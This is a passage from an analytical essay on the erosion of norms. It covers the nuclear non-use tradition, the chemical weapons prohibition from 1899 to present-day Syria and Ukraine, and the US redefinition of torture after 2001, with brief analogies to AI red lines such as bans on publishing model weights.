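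| Explanation | What private records should show | When restraint should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of nuclear retaliation | Against an enemy without nuclear weapons or a nuclear protector |
| Military disutility | Doubts about targets, stocks or effects | When a nuclear weapon would do the job and nothing else would |
| Tradition | Worry about reputation and precedent | When the gain is large, or the reputational cost looks small |
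| Taboo | "We don't do that", or no discussion | Rarely, and only over strong internal resistance |

Deterrence is the easiest explanation to test, and it poorly explains non-use outside direct confrontation between nuclear powers. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, nor did the Soviet Union use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Disutility, the view that nuclear weapons had little military use, explains some of the non-use in Korea but not why they weren't used against the Yalu dam. It is also hard to separate from the norm, because generals who favoured nuclear use in Korea tended to find suitable targets there, while those who opposed it tended not to. American forces had barely trained for battlefield nuclear war, which Tannenwald attributes partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as a normal weapon.

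Tannenwald's best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo, because they had no reason to exaggerate it. Dulles told his colleagues in private that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". But Dulles was worried about the consequences of other people's disapproval, as Nixon was later, and Paul's theory predicts that. The evidence for a taboo in the full sense is Cohen's hostile audience and a 1967 White House memo that called low-yield nuclear strikes "virtually unthinkable". John Sununu, the White House chief of staff during the Gulf War, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that."

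There is therefore evidence of both kinds of restraint, in different people at different times. Restraint based on consequences erodes more easily, because a leader who fears the consequences will reconsider when they seem less severe, whereas one who finds the act unthinkable won't weigh them at all. Nixon's restraint depended on other people's outrage, so it would have weakened as their outrage did.

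### Why "none" is easier to keep than "only a few"

By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. If people had objected to nuclear weapons because of the amount of destruction, the objection should not have applied to these small ones, and some military planners thought it didn't. Schelling's explanation for why it did is that people had no other obvious place to draw the line.

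Suppose two enemies want to keep a war limited but can't negotiate. Each has to guess which limit the other will recognize. They might allow nuclear weapons only below one kiloton, only at sea, or only against invading troops. All of these limits are defensible, so none stands out. An army that has used a one-kiloton weapon can argue that two kilotons is hardly different. Schelling turned the problem into a game in which people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that those who chose a simple, obvious limit would match each other, and that those who wrote anything more elaborate would have few matches or none.

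He made the same point about poison gas in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, but "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". People sometimes compared a small nuclear weapon to one little drink for a recovering alcoholic.

This also explains why salami tactics and moving baselines have done so little to weaken the taboo on nuclear use. Both require a first step too small to react to, but even the smallest nuclear strike would be the most conspicuous military event since 1945, however few people it killed.

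Defenders of the line therefore worried most about the mildest weapons. The neutron bomb would have killed people with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents argued in the 1960s, and again under President Carter, that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger bomb, and that this would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. Carter's government did not put it into production. The same concern ended plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. In the 1970s, energy analysts dismissed without argument a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns. Schelling thought the objection to "peaceful" explosions was that they would get people used to nuclear explosions.

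The argument has limits. No physical law makes the first nuclear strike lead to general war, and Schelling says only that escalation would "probably" follow. Planners have long imagined intermediate stages. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) describes a plan that advisers gave President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, with four phases of escalation ending in general nuclear war. Low-yield weapons keep such plans viable. The United States put a low-yield warhead on its submarine missiles around the start of 2020, on the theory that Russia might otherwise expect to get away with a small strike. That may deter Russia, but it also gives a future president a nuclear option that looks moderate.

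Schelling thought an all-or-nothing line was most vulnerable when crossing it would hardly matter. In 1954, Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs discussed using atomic bombs to relieve French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to the historian Schelling quotes, they were partly interested in "making the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable".

### What the public would approve

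If non-use is a taboo, a greater military advantage from breaking it should not change people's views much, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this by asking a sample of Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, varying how likely a nuclear or a conventional strike was to destroy it. About 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. Most opponents of the nuclear strike seemed mainly afraid of setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

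Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Their result counts against a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, at least among ordinary Americans. But it fits a tradition of non-use fairly well, since Schelling thought fear of precedent was what maintained the boundary.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino followed this in 2017 with a scenario modelled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* describes how they gave three nationally representative groups of Americans mock news stories about a war with Iran. In the stories, the United States could continue a ground war and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. A little over half preferred a nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and a little under half preferred it when it would kill 2 million. About 60 percent said they would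 approve of the larger strike if the president ordered it.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario in a 2024 online survey of 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the scenario gave no figure, 13.8 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. Support was highest among people with punitive views on matters such as the death penalty.

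The researchers then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using any nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Some of the rise is unsurprising, because a person can consistently reject killing 2 million people and accept killing 100,000. The people who had first seen only the smaller strike provide a better measure of the effect of comparison. They ended with the same three options, and 32.2 percent of them chose a nuclear one, so the order in which people saw the options apparently made a difference of about eight percentage points. Volokh's handgun ban similarly looks moderate once a wider ban is being considered, and a low-yield option on a president's list might look moderate in the same way.

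Americans are not unusual in this. In Lawfare, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz describes experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

These surveys show that a president who ordered a strike on a non-nuclear enemy could probably count on considerable public support. They are much weaker evidence of whether a president would order one. Respondents chose between two courses of action and were told that the bomb would work. A real president would have doubts about that, allies to consult, and the option of a negotiated peace. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that such scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. They instead built an experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons during the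 2016 election.

Evidence on elites suggests more restraint. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and experts played the leaders, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But wargames are also hypothetical, and the players did not have to answer for losing a real war.

The surveys are more worrying for the kind of restraint Nixon showed. He gave up Duck Hook because he expected an uproar. If later leaders read the polls and stop expecting one, they will lose that reason for restraint, even though no one has changed their mind about whether nuclear weapons are wrong.

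### Threats, treaties and tests since 2022

Days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. Russia later announced that it had moved nuclear weapons to Belarus. In November 2024 it revised its official doctrine to widen the conditions for nuclear use. The previous version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when the state's existence was in danger. The new one requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

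Russia did not carry out its nuclear threats, even when it lost territory. It gave up the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after claiming to annex the region, and in August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's own Kursk region. Western retaliation was a real possibility in both cases, so deterrence explains Russia's restraint just as well as a norm does.

The agreements around the norm have fared worse. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already withdrawn its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States never ratified. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to prepare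 proposals for possible Russian tests.

None of this breaks the norm against use, but Schelling would probably have worried most about the tests. He knew of no better argument for the test ban than its symbolic effect. He thought ratification by nearly 200 countries would add to the revulsion against nuclear weapons. A return to explosive testing would make nuclear explosions familiar again.

It is harder to say whether the threats weaken the norm. A nuclear threat frightens people partly because nuclear use would be so extraordinary, so Russia's threats drew some of their force from the taboo. Other governments also objected to them, and in November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The *Presentation Speech 2024* for the Nobel Peace Prize honoured Nihon Hidankyo, a movement of Hiroshima and Nagasaki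 survivors, for its work towards a world without nuclear weapons.

On the other hand, whoever makes a threat benefits if it seems to make opponents more cautious. Repeated threats also make it normal to discuss when a strike would be justified, and strategists have to plan for one. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, argues that limited nuclear war "may be unfamiliar, but it is not improbable". Planning for such a war doesn't mean favouring it, but it is very different from the Pentagon Cohen described, where anyone caught thinking seriously about using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have been in trouble.

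The threats so far have probably damaged the taboo more than the tradition of non-use. Leaders and analysts now openly weigh using nuclear weapons, which many of their predecessors refused to consider, but they still expect very severe consequences for any country that does. Erosion would be clearer if governments stopped condemning the threats, or if allies began to excuse a small strike in advance.

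### What a visible line can and cannot do

Everybody would know about a nuclear strike, so nobody could pass one off to the public as a technical adjustment. For that reason, Dulles couldn't erode the taboo from inside the government, even with the president's support and a growing arsenal. A waiver like those NASA gave the *Challenger* boosters would not have helped him.

However, visibility did not create the norm. During the first decade of non-use, hardly anyone thought of it as a tradition worth protecting, and it continued in 1953 partly because the Chinese agreed to terms. A conspicuous line can also be in the wrong place. The nuclear taboo forbids using even a small nuclear weapon against soldiers in a desert, and Tannenwald argues that it has also made other kinds of destruction easier to accept. In 1991 the United States and its allies used fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials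 compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. They also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from the resulting disease and shortages.

Among proposed AI limits, a ban on publishing a model's weights comes closest to an all-or-nothing line. A capability threshold is more like a limit on bomb size, because a model just over the threshold looks much like one just under it.

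## The chemical weapons prohibition: what happens after a violation

Unlike the nuclear taboo, which nobody has yet broken, the prohibition on chemical weapons can show what happens to a norm after a violation. Armies broke an early version on a huge scale in the First World War, Iraq broke its successor in the 1980s, and Syria did so in the 2010s. Yet nearly every government still belongs to the treaty that bans these weapons.

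### From a promise to an inspectorate

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the major powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a shell in service. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that it had kept its promise because its troops had fired no projectile. Britain also used gas that September, and by 1918 all the main armies were firing gas shells. They released some 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents during the war, killing more than 90,000 soldiers.

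The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of all poisonous gases in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and neither country was seriously punished for it.

In the Second World War the armies in Europe did not use gas against each other, even though Germany had invented nerve agents that its enemies did not have. (The Nazi government showed this restraint only on the battlefield; it murdered millions of people in gas chambers.) Fear of retaliation clearly mattered. When Winston Churchill asked in 1944 for a study of gas attacks on German cities, his military advisers warned that Germany would respond in kind. But Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence*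 that deterrence alone can't explain the non-use of either chemical or nuclear weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It has 193 member states, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members must declare their stocks and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

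The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone intends to harm people with it, apart from a few permitted uses such as policing. A closed list of chemicals would have encouraged states to develop new ones, much as Germany got around the wording of the 1899 ban by releasing gas from cylinders.

### Why gas and not bombs

Machine guns and high explosives killed far more people in the First World War than gas did, and nobody banned them. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price traces the moral arguments against gas from the Hague conferences to the Convention and finds that the ban owes much to accident. Governments found it easy to give up gas shells because they did not yet have any, and by the time gas was used, it was already seen as illegitimate. Powerful states later found it convenient to condemn the "poor man's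 bomb", a weapon that weaker states could afford. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas, as they did to pictures of civilians killed from the air.

The rival explanation is that gas was not very useful. The armies of 1914–18 released more than a tonne of gas for every soldier it killed, and it caused only about 1 percent of military deaths. Masks protect trained troops, the wind can change, and contaminated ground slows the attacker too. The record of violations fits this view fairly well, since Ethiopian soldiers, Iranian volunteers and Syrian civilians mostly had no masks and could not retaliate.

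However, poorly equipped opponents are common in war and gas attacks are rare. The prohibition also helps make the weapon useless, because an army that expects never to use gas won't train with it or improve it. Low military value is a good explanation of why states agreed to the ban, but it doesn't explain well why violators try so hard to hide what they did.

### Iraq: little penalty, and then an admission

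Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added tabun, a nerve agent, the next year. Experts sent by the United Nations confirmed the use of both in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until 1986, and it imposed no sanctions. The United States preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) recalls that the Reagan administration played down Iraq's attacks, and warns that violations can become routine if nobody responds to them.

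Iraq's conduct supports the warning. In March 1988 the Iraqi air force gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people, and American officials suggested that Iran was partly to blame. That July the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, publicly acknowledged that Iraq had used chemical weapons but said that Iran had used them first. Iraq had learned that it would face few consequences for the attacks, so it had less reason to keep denying them.

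The norm recovered anyway. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, and long-running negotiations produced the Convention soon afterwards. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, UN inspectors destroyed its chemical weapons. The weak response did a lot of damage during the Iran-Iraq War, but it did not permanently weaken the norm.

### Syria: a red line and a bargain

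In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were lower. After the attack Obama said, "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line." Price points out that the attack stirred foreign governments in a way that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

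No country used military force to uphold the prohibition. The British parliament voted against air strikes, and Obama turned to Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had carried the last of the declared stock out of the country for destruction. The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to an article in Good Authority, these events strengthened the norm. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, Chelsea German points to the Convention, which did not exist at the time of Halabja, to explain why the world responded so differently to this attack than to earlier violations.

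The attacks continued, and helicopters began dropping chlorine in 2014. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin later counted 336 chemical attacks during the war, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta, and blamed the government for 98 percent of the total. The OPCW's fact-finders, who need much stronger evidence, had confirmed use or likely use in 20 cases by 2025.

| Attack | Chemical | Who named the attacker, and when | Main response |
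|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Sarin | UN inspectors confirmed sarin but had no mandate to assign blame | Threat of strikes, then the disarmament deal |
| Talmenes, April 2014, and Sarmin, March 2015 | Chlorine | A joint UN–OPCW team blamed the government in 2016 | Russia and China vetoed sanctions |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | OPCW investigators blamed the air force in 2020 | Loss of voting rights in 2021 |
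| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | The joint team blamed the government that October | American missile strike within days; Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | OPCW investigators blamed the air force in 2023 | American, British and French strikes within a week |

The military strikes came long before investigators had finished their work, and in one case before they had started. The governments that carried out the strikes relied on their own intelligence, which made it easier for Russia and Syria to claim the charges were invented. When Russia shut down the joint team, other states moved the job of identifying those responsible to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff do this for attacks in Syria.

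In response to those investigators' first report, the OPCW gave Syria ninety days to declare everything connected with Ltamenah, disclose its remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), Syria did none of the three. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the member states took away Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, which they had never done to a member before. The punishment was mild, and the Syrian government was by then winning its war.

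### What the inspectors had missed

After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and they have since learned how incomplete the disarmament of 2013–14 was. Assad's officials had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014. By March 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

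Evidence can disappear even under a friendly government. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found that someone had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said the cylinders had ended up in a local scrapyard, where the inspectors saw parts that might have come from them. The same month, the OPCW blamed Assad's air force for an attack in October 2016, in which a gas cylinder dropped on a cave system at Kafr Zeita injured 35 people.

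In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's vote. In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria destroyed the first leftover chemical missile in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

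The 2013 agreement removed most of what Syria admitted to having but left it able to keep using gas. The agreement was probably still worth making, since 1,300 tonnes of chemicals could have killed a great many people. But the government obstructed the inspectors, who could not get the rest and gained real access only when that government lost power.

### Chlorine, poisonings and tear gas

If the norm is eroding, it is most likely to do so at its edges, where people can dispute whether an attack counts.

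Chlorine is the clearest example. Cities need it to purify water, so the OPCW cannot remove it from a country as it removed sarin. Using chlorine as a weapon is as illegal as using sarin, but each attack usually killed few people, and the attacker could deny having any chemical weapons. In 2015 Obama said that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, although its use as one could be prohibited. For years governments condemned the chlorine attacks and did little else. The strikes after the Douma attack, which killed more than 40 people, suggest that governments were responding more to the number and visibility of the deaths than to the chemical used.

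Assassins have used nerve agents in very small amounts, far from any battlefield. North Korean agents killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of the country's leader, with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport in 2017. The next year someone tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, and more than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats. In 2019 the OPCW's members added the Novichok family to the list of chemicals under the tightest control, their first addition to that list.

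That response broadened the prohibition, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the poisonings. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon, whatever its source. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings.

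Tear gas is an even harder case because police forces use it legally. The Convention forbids it only "as a method of warfare". Soldiers under attack can't easily tell one gas from another, and tear gas can help kill people by forcing them out of cover. American troops used it that way in Vietnam, and the US government argued openly that the Geneva Protocol did not apply to it.

Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reported that Western intelligence services believe Russia now does the same in Ukraine. Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022. About 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent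 from the First World War. Russia denies all of this and accuses Ukraine of using banned munitions.

The best-documented attack took place on 20 September 2024, when a drone dropped a grenade on a Ukrainian border guards' post near the village of Illinka. Two laboratories working for the OPCW found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and in a soil sample. OPCW teams have since confirmed CS in other samples from the front. They have not said who used it, because their power to name perpetrators covers only Syria.

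Ukraine therefore investigated the attack itself, with technical help from the OPCW, and in November 2026 became the first to publish an investigation linking the gas to Russian forces. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, but it did not thereby endorse the conclusion. Ukrainian prosecutors have also named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect in ordering at least seven such attacks (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

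### Worn down or kept alive?

Many observers conclude that repeated use with few penalties has weakened the norm. After the Douma attack, RAND titled a 2018 publication *A Norm in Crisis*, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes the global ban as "eroding fast". On this view, each unpunished attack leads future attackers to expect no punishment, as Iraq's experience did.

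Price takes the opposite view. Soon after Ghouta, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because most other governments condemned it and both sides in Syria denied using gas, which conceded that its use would be wrong. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) looks at the nature of the violations, other states' reactions, the match between belief and practice, and the strength of the institutions, and still finds no overall trend of erosion.

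Denial is weaker evidence than Price makes it sound. It shows that the violator expects admitting the act to have negative consequences, but these may be minor, and the lie itself can help to avoid them. Syria's denials gave Russia something to cite when it vetoed sanctions. Condemnation can be self-serving too. The book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that states used the taboo to advance their own interests, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse.

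Tear gas provides a better test because a government could easily defend its use as harmless. The United States did so in the 1960s, but Russia, accused of using the same gas in the same way, denies it. Together with the listing of Novichok and the ruling on epibatidine, this suggests that governments now count more things as violations than they used to, which is the reverse of erosion. But if Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, governments have answered thousands of small attacks with little more than statements. Governments still judge conduct by the norm, but it has become less effective at restraining states that can absorb the criticism.

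### Detection, attribution and response

A violator pays a price only if three things happen in turn. Somebody has to detect the violation, somebody has to establish who did it, and others have to respond. Suppose investigators detect nine attacks in ten, name the attacker in half of those, and governments penalize one named attacker in five. The chance of a penalty is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 percent. Perfect detection would raise it only to 10 percent, but penalizing every named attacker would raise it to 45 percent. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the steps affect each other, since governments find it easier to act on a finding that others trust.)

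The chemical weapons prohibition has an advantage at the first step. As a post on the blog Duck of Minerva notes, it forbids any use, whereas the norm protecting civilians forbids only deliberate attacks, and intentions are hard to prove. Attribution has been slower and more political. States had to create a mechanism for it specially for Syria, and the OPCW still can't open an investigation on its own initiative in Sudan, where it considers the allegations serious. Responses have varied most, and Iraq, Syria and Russia each had a powerful backer or a veto to protect them.

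Which of these steps would fail depends on the AI red line. A company can't publish a model's weights in secret, so a ban on publishing them depends almost entirely on whether anyone responds to a violation. Outsiders may not even detect that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because they rely largely on the developer's own tests. The inspectors in Syria were in a similar position. They had doubted the government's declaration since 2014 but found the hidden bombs only after that government fell.

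## The torture prohibition after 2001: redefinition from within

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, American interrogators used methods such as waterboarding, in which they strapped a prisoner down and poured water over a cloth on his face until he felt he was drowning. Unlike Syria, which denied using gas at all, the American government eventually admitted using these methods. But it maintained that they were not torture, relying on a definition that its own lawyers had narrowed.

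### A rule without exceptions

The *Convention against Torture*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that officials intentionally inflict, or allow others to inflict, for purposes such as extracting information. Governments may suspend some human rights in an emergency, but under Article 2 "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war, can justify torture.

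More than 120 countries had ratified the Convention against Torture by 2000. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban*, call the norm at the time only "somewhat robust", because many of those countries still tortured people. The norm looked more secure in the United States. American diplomats had helped draft the Convention, and in 1999 the government told the UN that torture was a crime throughout the country and that no circumstances could excuse it.

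The weak point in the definition of torture was the word "severe", because severity is a matter of degree. When the United States ratified the Convention in 1994, it recorded its view that torture requires a specific intention to cause severe pain. *American Torture from the Philippines to Iraq* argues that the norm makes it easy for officials to describe what they do as something less than torture, because no clear point separates torture from milder mistreatment.

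### The lawyers' definition

On 7 February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions' protections for prisoners would not cover al-Qaeda or Taliban detainees. The armed forces would treat them humanely as a matter of policy and follow the Conventions' principles only "to the extent appropriate and consistent with military necessity". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) criticizes the decision for replacing a legal duty with a policy open to interpretation.

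The next month the CIA took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. CIA lawyers had already considered whether "a novel application of the necessity defense" could protect officers who tortured someone to save lives. On 1 August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government authoritative legal advice, issued two memos.

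Jay Bybee signed the first memo, and John Yoo did most of the drafting. They concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They had borrowed this wording from laws on emergency medical benefits. Mental harm had to last for months or years. Severe pain also had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", a phrase the Office of Legal Counsel quoted in later advice. An interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain but whose aim was to get information might therefore not be a torturer.

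Bybee and Yoo went further, arguing that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator even if he did break the law against torture, and that the law could not limit the president's conduct of a war. These arguments abandon the rule that the definition claimed to respect. Scholars use the term "contestation" for open disputes about a norm, and they distinguish disputes about whether a norm applies to a case from disputes about whether it is right. Schmidt and Sikkink argue that the American government appeared to be disputing whether the norm against torture applied while secretly disputing the norm itself.

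The other memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), approved ten techniques for interrogating Abu Zubaydah. They included slapping him, slamming him against a flexible wall, keeping him awake, shutting him in a small box with insects, and waterboarding him.

The CIA's interrogation techniques came from a military course that teaches American troops to withstand interrogation by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions. The course's designers had based some of the techniques on methods that Chinese interrogators used in the Korean War to obtain false confessions. Two psychologists who had worked on the course, neither of whom had interrogated anyone, drew up the CIA's list. The CIA had told Congress in 1989 that inhumane methods "will probably result in false answers", but it did not review its past experience with such methods before the program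 began.

### From one prisoner to Abu Ghraib

The lawyers had approved ten techniques for one man. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the CIA detained at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them. In at least 17 cases, interrogators used them without authorization from headquarters. Until mid-2004, interrogators also routinely kept detainees naked and manipulated their food, which the Justice Department had not approved. The CIA put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of one secret prison, where a detainee chained half-naked to the concrete floor died in November 2002, probably of cold.

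The methods also reached the military. Staff from the American prison at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba attended training based on the same course and asked permission to use similar techniques. The FBI and military lawyers objected, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved many of the techniques that December. He added a note asking why prisoners' standing was limited to four hours when he stood for eight to ten hours a day. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, after the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, protested.

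By then interrogators in Afghanistan had begun using the techniques. A special operations unit in Iraq obtained the rules used in Afghanistan, changed the letterhead and adopted them. In late summer 2003 Guantanamo's commander took a team to Iraq to advise on interrogation, and the American command there soon issued its own list of techniques. At Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, soldiers used dogs, nudity and stress positions on detainees.

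The Armed Services Committee concluded that senior officials' authorization of harsh techniques was a direct cause of the abuse at Abu Ghraib and also conveyed to soldiers that mistreating detainees was acceptable, according to *Levin, McCain Release Executive Summary and Conclusions of Report* (Senator Levin's Office, 2008). The committee rejected officials' claim that a few low-ranking soldiers were to blame, although nobody in Washington had approved the sexual humiliation shown in the photographs. At each new site, people compared their conduct with a list of techniques already in use elsewhere, much as NASA's engineers compared each burned O-ring with the last. Few people at these sites would have known what conditions the lawyers had attached to the techniques.

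### Secrecy and disclosure

The CIA and the White House deliberately withheld information about the interrogations from other officials, whereas senior managers at NASA missed the O-ring problem without anyone having to hide it. They did not brief the secretaries of state and defense on the details until September 2003, and a CIA email from that July recorded the White House's fear that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, "would blow his stack" if he knew. CIA records show no briefing of the president on the specific techniques before April 2006, although Bush later wrote that he had approved them himself. In 2005 the CIA destroyed its videotapes of two detainees' interrogations, shortly after its lawyers raised the concern that Congress might find out about the tapes, according to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (Feinstein, 2014).

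Secrecy had protected the new definition, and it did not last long once it became public. Photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared in April 2004, and someone leaked the Bybee memorandum in June. The Justice Department withdrew it within weeks. The department's ethics investigators, the Office of Professional Responsibility, recorded how other lawyers reacted to the memorandum. The dean of Yale Law School called the lawyers who wrote it "blatantly wrong".

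A replacement memo in December 2004 dropped the comparison with organ failure and began by calling torture abhorrent. But its author wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standard. In 2005, although the definition had moved most of the way back towards the ordinary meaning of torture, the department again approved waterboarding and most of the other techniques.

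In November 2005 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had secret prisons in eastern Europe. By the time Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the programme had effectively ended that year because of press disclosures, legal worries and other countries' reluctance to host the prisons.

### Whether it worked

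The CIA told the Justice Department that its interrogation techniques had saved lives by producing intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and the department's lawyers relied on this claim when they declared the techniques legal. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the 20 successes the CIA cited most often and found every claim wrong "in fundamental respects". In some cases the detainee's information had played no part. In others the government already had the information, or the detainee had provided it before interrogators used the techniques. Of the 39 detainees known to have been subjected to the techniques, seven produced no intelligence at all, and several detainees fabricated information.

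The CIA disputed the committee's account of all but two of the 20 cases, according to Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014). Six Republicans on the committee wrote that they had "no doubt" the programme had saved lives, as KEYT reported. Because a criminal investigation was under way, the committee's staff interviewed no CIA officers, but they read more than six million pages of records and transcripts of earlier interviews.

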